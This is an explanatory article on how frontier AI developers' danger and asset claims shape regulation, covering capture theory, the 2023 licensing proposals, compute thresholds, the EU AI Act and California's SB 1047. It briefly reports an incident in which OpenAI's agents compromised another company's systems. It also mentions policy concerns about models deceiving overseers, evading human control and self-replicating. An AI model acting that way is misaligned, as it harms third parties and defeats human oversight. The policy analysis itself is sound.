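# How AI developers use claims of catastrophic capability in policy: the "frontier risk" framing and its effects on regulation

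## What a frontier-risk claim is and how it can give a company influence over rules

Companies that build the most advanced AI models regularly warn governments that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into critical computer systems, or act outside its makers' control. The same companies also tell governments that the models are a national strength and that the country must not fall behind China. Both messages have been common in AI policy debates since 2023, especially in the United States, and many come from a few firms, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Critics suspect that the firms use talk of "frontier risk" to get rules that suit them. Defenders answer that the risks are real and that the firms are best placed to see them, though both sides could be right about the same company.

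A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "Highest capability" is hard to write into a statute, so laws usually use the amount of computation that went into training, the developer's revenue, or both. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball gave several reasons for concentrating on these models. New abilities tend to appear in frontier models first and then spread quickly, since Ball estimated that a capability which is expensive today should cost about a tenth as much within a year or so. Monitoring frontier models therefore lets governments see new abilities before they become widespread. It is also practical, because only a few firms build such models and a government can follow them without first hiring a large technical staff.

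A *danger claim* is a developer's statement that its own models, or similar ones, could cause catastrophic harm. For example, OpenAI announced in its post *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI believed that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without someone directing each step.

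An *asset claim* is a developer's statement that its models, or its lead, are vital to national security or to competition with China. In an October filing to the White House, OpenAI (2025) called electricity a "strategic asset" because it underpins the American lead in AI and, through that lead, the country's economic strength and national security. A company can make both asset claims and danger claims without contradicting itself, because both start from the premise that its models are exceptionally powerful, even though a danger claim seems to be a reason for restraint and an asset claim a reason for help.

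Either claim can help a company gain *regulatory standing*, a recognised role in making or applying rules, such as drafting text, advising officials, supplying evidence or choosing evaluators. Submitting comments to the government is not enough to gain standing. In February 2025, the White House invited all interested parties to submit ideas for its AI Action Plan, in a request on the website of NITRD, a federal coordination office. OpenAI (2025) stated in its submission that the government could reuse the text without attribution. The nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, or CDT (2025), used the same wording a day later, so the statement does not show that OpenAI had a special role in drafting the plan. A company begins to gain standing when officials need something they cannot easily get from anyone else, which for frontier models is usually evidence.

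### How a test result becomes a declaration of danger

A developer has access to its model months before anyone else does. It can run versions with the safeguards switched off, and it holds the records of how customers use the product. Ball listed tasks that a governance system for frontier AI should encourage, including research on controlling models, monitoring for illicit requests, and giving models to government for security tests before release. He thought only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for any of them.

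The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), cites earlier work that describes existing regulators as lacking the authority, expertise and money to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively, and therefore turning to industry experts. He concludes that governments should mostly leave new technology to general law on fraud, injury and contract, because laws written for a particular technology end up protecting incumbents. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), a study of industry influence, also start from regulators' lack of resources, but they consider some industry participation unavoidable and desirable because it gives regulators information they could not otherwise get.

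Developers support frontier-risk claims mainly through *safety frameworks*, their own published policies linking dangerous capability levels to safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, eleven described safeguards for deployment, and eight named conditions under which the company would halt a release. Under a typical framework, the company describes a dangerous ability in advance, chooses and runs tests for it, judges whether the model has reached the threshold, and applies the safeguards it wrote for that level.

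Astra went through this process in public. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find zero-day flaws (ones the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity across many hardened, critical systems in real use, and build working attacks that exploit them. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

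On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after a few days of internal testing, it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. In later tests, its model Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it tested the model on a private set of 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than the company's previous model and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took over the underlying machine. By 1 September, "cannot rule out" had become a formal designation.

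This is much more specific than a bare warning, and outsiders can check part of it. OpenAI said it was disclosing the two unreported flaws to the software's maintainers, who will know whether they are real. But outsiders can't check the results from the private test set. The published scores also come from a version of Astra with special cyber access, so an ordinary customer who reran the public tests would be testing a different configuration. And the threshold contains words such as "many" and "hardened", which OpenAI uses its own judgement to apply.

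In the same post, the developer also judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. METR had observed in 2025 that there is no agreed method for deciding what level of risk is acceptable. So the developer measured the danger, named it and cleared the product for sale under its own document. The finding may still be correct, and a company that found such abilities and kept quiet would deserve more criticism than one that published. But anyone who wants to dispute the result, or base a law on it, has to start from the company's account.

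### From Stigler's thesis to a modern test of capture

This worry is usually called *regulatory capture*, which means that industry influence bends regulation, or its absence, towards private interests and against the public interest. The idea goes back mainly to the Chicago economist George Stigler. His 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* argued that an industry usually obtains its regulation for itself, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that paper.

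Stigler asked why an industry with political influence would seek regulation instead of cash. He gave the example of quotas on oil imports into the United States, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. By his estimate, $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But new refiners would have claimed a share of the cash, while the quotas kept the benefit with existing firms. From such cases, he hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. He also cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

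The official reason for the oil quotas was national defence, a reason Stigler thought would make oilmen laugh out loud. He argued that if defence were really the aim, a tariff would have achieved it more economically, because the Treasury would have kept the money. A similar question is useful for any asset claim. Even if the technology matters to national security, is the favour the company wants the cheapest way to provide that security?

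Stigler's evidence is less tidy than the slogan, because his leading example does not show the biggest firms taking everything. In the figures he printed for 1959, the smallest refiners had import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest had only 3.8 per cent. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more weight in politics than in the market. One essay in ProMarket on the article's fiftieth anniversary put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

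Stigler held that one should work out a law's purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will always find some. They define capture as the intent and action of an industry repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They therefore hold that anyone alleging capture should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry deliberately did enough to cause a good part of the move.

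Carpenter and Moss admit that their high standard of evidence may cause them to miss some real cases. They apply it to a letter often cited in writing on regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it got older. The letter is damning, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records what one man with a stake in the matter predicted, and historians would still have to show that the commission behaved that way. The same caution applies to an AI executive's leaked email.

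Carpenter and Moss add two distinctions that matter for AI. In *weak* capture, special interests reduce the benefit of a rule, but the public is still better off with it than without it. In *strong* capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced. They also distinguish *corrosive* capture, which works by removing rules. One of the tools they describe is pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. A company that warns of catastrophe and then helps to water down the resulting bill could be a case of corrosive capture. Stigler's account, in which incumbents use rules to keep out newcomers, would not cover that company.

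The hardest part of the test is determining the public interest. Moss's co-author suggested in ProMarket that one could infer it from the statutes Congress has passed. This helps when an agency drifts from its mandate, but much less when the dispute is over whether Congress should pass a statute at all.

Wei and colleagues treat lobbying as only a means by which capture can happen. They don't count it as capture when a company lobbies hard for a rule that serves everyone, or when a legislature writes a bad rule without any company's involvement. An engineer who truthfully tells a regulator what a model can do is supplying evidence, even if her employer benefits, but the risk of capture begins when the employer chooses which results the regulator sees. Wei and colleagues use the term *information capture* for influence that works by shaping what policymakers know. They also doubt the sincerity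 of some of the firms and investors who accuse others of capture, since these accusers have their own products and investments.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described an alliance whose members need not share any beliefs. Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers wanted the same laws because the closures removed their legal competition for the day.

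In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle sharpened the theory by stressing that bootleggers care far more about a rule's details than its principle. They want a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, because a ban on drinking it would be no use to them. One of his cases is the American clean-air law of 1977, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power station, including stations that burned clean coal. This pleased most environmental groups as well as the producers of dirty eastern coal, whose western rivals could no longer market their coal's cleanliness as an advantage. Yandle treats some rule designs as clues to this kind of alliance, such as stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, or a standard that prescribes a technology one firm already uses. An AI counterpart might be a law that requires tests one developer already runs.

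Such an alliance is not by itself regulatory capture. The Baptists may be right about drink, and a rule that somebody profits from may still be a good rule. Because sincere supporters and people who profit can back the same measure, an observer cannot infer from the presence of one group that the other is absent.

AI fits the theory imperfectly in one respect. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers are separate groups, whereas a single AI company may employ both researchers who are truly frightened of what they are building and the people who sell it. Yandle described something close to this in the campaign over the Kyoto climate treaty, where he saw bootleggers making the moral argument themselves. His example is American corn growers, who defended their ethanol subsidy as a remedy for global warming. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a George Washington University working paper, adds that the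 moral argument which wins can change dramatically from one administration to the next. If so, a company may well talk mostly about catastrophe under one president and mostly about national strength under another, and the change need not mean that it was lying either time.

### An invented compliance bill

A rule can favour large firms even if nobody designed it to. Suppose a law requires every developer of general-purpose models to keep a safety team, pay for outside tests and file reports, and complying costs $10 million a year whatever the firm's size. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a firm with $20 billion in annual revenue, but 10 per cent for a firm with $100 million, which might wipe out the smaller firm's profit.

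If the legislature exempts every firm with revenue below $500 million, the small firm pays nothing, but a firm that has just reached $500 million must pay the full cost at once. That cost is 2 per cent of its revenue, still forty times the giant's share. The exemption therefore leaves the burden on the mid-sized challenger, which is perhaps the competitor that the giant worries about more.

Real industries show the same pattern. Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, gave the example of American drug approval, where the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective burdens an established company much less than a small innovator. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he also pointed to the bank-safety rules of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the business. Peltzman accepted that such rules may do more good than harm. An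 uneven burden is therefore a reason to check who asked for the rule and how they wanted it written, but it falls well short of proof.

This calculation assumes that the cost is the same for every firm. If it rose with the number or size of a firm's models, the larger firm would pay more and the gap would narrow. The effect also depends on what the threshold measures. Ball warned that a threshold based on today's frontier models will cover more and more developers as the frontier advances, including some small firms that lack the resources to comply. He also noted that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but owed much of their ability to a later stage of training. He proposes regulating the leading firms as companies instead of trying to define which models the rules cover.

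### What each motive predicts

A company might make danger claims because it is worried, because it wants influence over the rules, or because alarm helps it sell. Each motive should lead to different behaviour. A worried company should support binding rules even when they cost it money or slow it down. A company that wants influence should prefer rules that fall harder on its rivals, or that let it make the important choices, such as which tests to run and what counts as safe enough. If the company is using alarm to sell, its warnings should cluster around launches and fundraising, or accompany a version of the product that only chosen customers can get.

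Each of these predictions can fail. A sincere company may favour rules that hurt its rivals because it thinks they are careless. A cynical one may accept a costly rule to avoid a worse one, which is roughly what Olney advised the railroads to do. A visible sacrifice can also be profitable. Yandle describes how the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land to comply with rules protecting the spotted owl. The same protection closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, timber prices rose sharply, and the company's quarterly profit was 81 per cent higher than a year earlier. The relevant measure is therefore the speaker's cost relative to everyone else's.

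Warnings that coincide with a product launch are weaker evidence of a commercial motive than they look. METR found that safety frameworks typically call for testing models before deployment, so an honest company that follows its framework will publish its most alarming findings around the time it launches a product.

Astra fits all three motives. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after an incident in which its agents had compromised another company's systems, held back its largest training run until 28 August, and delayed parts of Astra's release. Delay puts a company at a disadvantage in a race, so these steps are consistent with real worry. OpenAI also wrote the definition of "Critical" and judged its own safeguards sufficient. An official who later had to define a dangerous cyber model might well start from OpenAI's wording, which would give the company influence over the rules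 even if no one sought that influence.

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. Its *Safety overview* (2026) opened by calling Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, and in the next sentence its first to reach the Critical level. OpenAI greeted the public with "Welcome to the AGI era", and Axios put the phrase in its headline (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine that matches people across all kinds of tasks. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the strongest cyber abilities. Holding them back keeps a dangerous tool away from criminals, but it probably also makes security departments want it more.

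A single launch cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a series of cases might. Evidence of sincerity would include a company backing a binding rule under which it stood to lose more than its rivals, giving a warning when it had no product to promote, or letting somebody else choose the tests. If the company repeatedly supported regulation except for the provisions that applied to it, that would be evidence against its sincerity.

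## The 2023 licensing proposals and the compute thresholds that followed

At the start of 2023, "frontier AI" was not yet a policy category. By the end of the year, President Biden had ordered developers to report on their largest models, and EU negotiators had agreed on a compute threshold for identifying the riskiest ones. Some of the ideas came from people who worked for the companies that the rules would affect. The best-known public request for licensing came on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that powerful AI models should require a licence.

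### What Altman proposed to license

PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) described the proposal as a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. Altman's own wording varied that day. In his opening remarks, he suggested that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), mentioned "licensing or registration requirements". The "or" allows for a weaker rule, because registration may mean no more than telling the government that a model exists, while the government can refuse a licence.

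Altman was most specific when Senator John Kennedy demanded concrete rules. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a quickly produced record of the hearing, he proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Before release, models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results.

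The proposed licences would not have applied to ChatGPT as it was then. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, and that current models' capabilities did not call for a licensing agency. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what threshold should trigger licensing, Altman said a limit on training computation would be easiest, but he preferred one based on capabilities, which he thought would be more accurate. His examples were manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. He wanted lighter treatment for small companies, researchers and open-source developers (those who publish their models for anyone to download), but added that they might still need some rules. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

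On paper, the licensing proposal would have burdened OpenAI more than most of its rivals, as one would expect if the company were sincere. It also gave OpenAI standing with regulators. Altman promised to send Kennedy and Ossoff more detail on which capabilities should count as dangerous. When Kennedy asked if he would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said he loved his job and offered to recommend other people. The senators had asked for this help, so his offers do little to prove a scheme.

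The senators and witnesses saw the risk of capture themselves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, warned that rules might be so burdensome that only big companies could comply. Marcus, who sat next to Altman, also said Altman's sincerity was physically apparent. Senator Josh Hawley thought agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and preferred to let injured people sue. Senator Richard Blumenthal worried about expertise, and told the witnesses that "you guys will run circles around" an agency without its own scientists.

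IBM opposed a new agency. Its witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Altman said one danger of regulation was that it might slow American industry and let China move faster, so from the start he was describing AI as an asset as well as a danger.

The law firm Pillsbury listed four senators, from both parties, who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. Congress did not create one.

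### From a one-sentence warning to a regulatory design

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher, also signed, which makes it hard to treat the statement as purely a corporate product.

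The statement was nearly impossible to check, since it gave no probability and described no test. It also asked for no particular policy, so signing it committed a company to nothing. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March had gone further, calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that the letter drew over 30,000 signatures and that other researchers complained it neglected harms AI was already causing. Altman rejected the pause at the Senate hearing. He preferred safety standards and audits, and he saw no reason not to train the next model.

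In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the detailed design. It defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive tailored disinformation, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, or evading human control. Anderljung and colleagues thought no existing model had reached that point, but that regulators should assume the next generation might.

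Nine of the paper's 24 authors had ties to firms that would have to follow the rules it proposed. Four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. The ninth had contributed as a contractor for OpenAI. The others came mostly from universities and think tanks, with two from the law firm Akin Gump. The paper was not a company position, and it carries a notice that neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorse all of it.

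They proposed three building blocks:

1. Experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives would develop safety standards, possibly with government coordination.
2. Developers would register and report, so that regulators could see what they were building.
3. Governments would make sure that developers complied, through penalties or, for the riskiest activities, licences.

Regulators could require a licence at two points. A deployment licence would work like drug approval, with the developer showing that it had met the standards before releasing a model widely. A development licence would apply before training, because someone might steal a dangerous model, or its developer might use it internally, long before any release. According to the paper, licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023 and could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and regulation that drew on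 industry expertise risked a pro-industry bias. It proposed building institutions that could resist private influence, and getting detailed input from academia and civil society before starting to implement any of the proposals.

People outside the AI companies also asked for licences, some more insistently than the developers. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who wanted a licensing regime under which tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world". His proposal went further than anything Altman asked of open-source developers.

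### Voluntary commitments and two government institutes

On 21 July 2023, while Congress debated, the White House accepted promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, and share information about risks. No regulator could punish a company for breaking these promises. Most of them applied only to models more powerful overall than those already on the market, with GPT-4 named as one example, so they again excluded products then on sale.

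Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, shared practices and contact with governments. Only developers of frontier models could join, and the Forum itself defined "frontier model". Restricting membership was sensible for exchanging technical secrets about dangerous models. The Forum also gave the four companies a common channel to officials under the "frontier" label, which officials were beginning to use for regulation.

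Britain then brought the term into international diplomacy. At a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Company executives attended alongside ministers. Around the time of the summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, now known as UK AISI and CAISI respectively.

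The institutes were probably the year's best answer to Blumenthal's worry. A public institute could hire researchers, write its own tests and compare models from different companies. But it had no legal right to see an unreleased model and could do so only if the developer agreed.

### What 10^26 and 10^25 operations triggered

Nobody can be sure of a model's capabilities before training it, but developers plan in advance how much computation to buy. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested computation as a simple, objective proxy for capability. They gave 10^26 operations as an example threshold and thought a blanket exemption below it might be appropriate at first. On public estimates, that much computation would cost roughly $100 million or more, so a developer above the threshold could probably afford to comply.

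The paper made no definite recommendation and acknowledged the weakness of a compute threshold. Better methods let developers get more capability from the same computation, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. The paper suggested a threshold that falls automatically to compensate.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations that did not fall automatically. A company training a model above it, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protections against theft, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order included a version of the paper's second building block, reporting, but left out licensing, so companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

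The order's wording also resembles the paper's. Its definition of a dangerous model covers three of the paper's four examples, all except disinformation, and both texts describe models evading human control "through means of deception" ("and obfuscation" in the paper, "or obfuscation" in the order). This is good evidence that the two texts share an origin, but weaker evidence that any company got what it wanted, since most of the paper's authors did not work for one.

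The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if training takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Developers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not require a licence either, because developers do not have to wait for approval before release. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, cites the order and the Act side by side, although the order required developers to report and the Act requires them to manage risk continuously.

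One model shows the practical difference. A common rule of thumb counts six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of one) of training text. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta trained its model with nearly four times the compute of the European threshold, but well under half that of the American one. Meta therefore had no duty to report the model under the order, but the model is presumed to pose systemic risk under the European rules. No publicly known model exceeded 10^26 when Biden signed the order, so at first the American duty applied only to plans for future models. The European threshold was low enough to cover models already in use, probably including GPT-4.

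### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Eight months before Altman's testimony, OpenAI was arguing for less regulation in Europe. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes European Commission records that TIME obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk" by default, which would subject them to strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September, the company sent officials a seven-page white paper in which it said "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though someone could use it for high-risk purposes.

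OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It asked for exceptions in education and employment, such as for software that drafts exam questions for a person to check. It also wanted to be able to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

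The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 favoured OpenAI on the main points. It dropped the amendment and no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. Instead, it gave developers of "foundation models" a smaller set of duties, including assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said of OpenAI that "they got what they asked for". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, told Perrigo that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

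OpenAI got what it asked for, but that doesn't show that its lobbying was the reason. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same general approach, in which the heaviest duties fall on whoever puts AI to a risky use. OpenAI sent its white paper to the Commission and the Council, while the June text was the Parliament's. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, between the white paper and the June text, and gave lawmakers their own reasons to rethink how the Act treated general-purpose models. Establishing causation would require evidence such as an official's account of why the amendment failed, or a change that only OpenAI had requested. OpenAI's spokesperson told TIME that the company had commented at policymakers' request, which makes the contact look less aggressive but doesn't show how much it influenced the text.

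The June text, which TIME called final, was only the Parliament's position for negotiations with the member states. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pushed to replace binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct, a position that suited Mistral, a young French developer of open models. The final law kept general-purpose models out of the high-risk category, as OpenAI had wanted in 2022, but it added the systemic-risk tier for the largest models, which placed OpenAI under a different set of strict duties.

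OpenAI could honestly have held both positions, since in Brussels it was discussing GPT-3 and rules written for products such as hiring software, while in Washington it was discussing future models that might be far more dangerous. It may also have changed its mind after seeing what GPT-4 could do. Still, both positions conveniently kept its existing products out of the strictest regime. Altman's request for a US licensing agency also sits awkwardly with his statement to reporters in London the same month that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He later said that the company had no plans to leave.

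### Did the proposals really spare small and open developers?

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture, and thought their campaign would probably leave a few companies in control of AI. Both men signed a statement defending openness that Mozilla organised. Meta gave its models away and would have suffered from limits on doing so, which is a reason to check LeCun's argument but not to dismiss it.

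Supporters replied that the proposals exempted small developers. Altman had asked for such an exemption in the Senate, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted clear exemptions to avoid overburdening small and academic developers. They also suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations pay for licences. A start-up with a few million dollars for computation would have trained models with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so it had little to fear from the proposed rules or from Biden's order.

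The reply is much weaker for open models. Anderljung and colleagues recognized that someone could download a model trained with just under the threshold amount of computation and train it further until it exceeded the threshold. One solution they suggested was to set minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with "one or two orders of magnitude" less computation than the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, those requirements would start at 10^25 or 10^24. Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, so a 10^24 cutoff would have applied to its open release but not to a closed model trained with the same amount of computation.

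The AI Act exempts developers of open models from some of the documentation requirements for general-purpose models, unless the model has systemic risk. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model is not exempt because it falls into that category.

Meta can afford lawyers, but the start-ups and university groups that build on models they could never train are more exposed, because they depend on a large company's willingness to keep publishing. An exemption for small developers does not help them if the rules discourage the large developer from releasing its models. Ng and LeCun had a stronger case here than in their claims about motive. The 2023 paper's reason for treating open release differently was real, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Whether that reason was strong enough in 2023 depended on how dangerous the models were, and the paper conceded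 that none had yet shown the capabilities it warned about.

### Where the instruments stand now

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending the federal reporting requirement. It had applied to the few companies large enough to owe reports for less than fifteen months. Altman's emphasis had also changed. Fortune (2025) contrasted his 2023 call for a licensing agency with his Senate testimony in May 2025, when he urged the country to keep doing what had worked and not "make a silly mistake".

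The 2023 commitments remain voluntary. Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in 2024. The British and American AI Safety Institutes still operate, but they are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests models for the US government, a role that became more prominent in 2026.

Europe has the strongest of these instruments. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its mildest tool is a request for information, in which it must give its purpose, the information it requires and a deadline. A developer that supplies incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, demand changes, or restrict the model's sale in the EU. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual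 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

This gives a public authority a legal right to evidence that developers had previously shared voluntarily. The United States has no federal equivalent. However, the 10^26 figure from Biden's order remained in use after the order was revoked, because California legislators had adopted it in their own frontier AI bills.

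## California's frontier AI bills: SB 1047, SB 53 and the charge of fear-mongering

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophe, and let the state sue them if they did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year later. Companies that had asked for regulation in general terms now had to write to legislators about particular clauses. Their letters are therefore better evidence of whether they would accept binding rules than the 2023 testimony is.

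### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text of SB 1047, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million. It would also have covered anyone who further trained such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have been adjusted only for inflation.

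The bill was about "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

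Before training a model, developers would have had to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, with a redacted version for the public. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

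If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model whose training computation cost $200 million, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, or a court order before any harm occurred.

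One clause would have made the leading companies' own safety frameworks part of the legal standard, giving those companies some influence over it. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered how its protocol compared with those of firms with similarly powerful models. A firm whose framework was worse than its rivals' would have been at a disadvantage. The bill guarded more carefully against industry influence on its Board of Frontier Models. One of the nine seats went to someone from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

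### Google, Meta and Musk

Most large developers opposed the bill. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) quotes Google's warning to lawmakers that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no agreed benchmarks for the tests it required. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* has more of his letter. Sherman was right about the benchmarks, but Meta had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test future models for dangerous abilities, so it presumably thought some useful testing was possible.

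Meta had a better argument about open models. Wiener correctly replied that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing", and the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. But developers also had to take reasonable care that "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, did not cause critical harm. Meta could not recall Llama once people had downloaded it, so this duty was harder for Meta to meet than for a company that sells access to a closed model.

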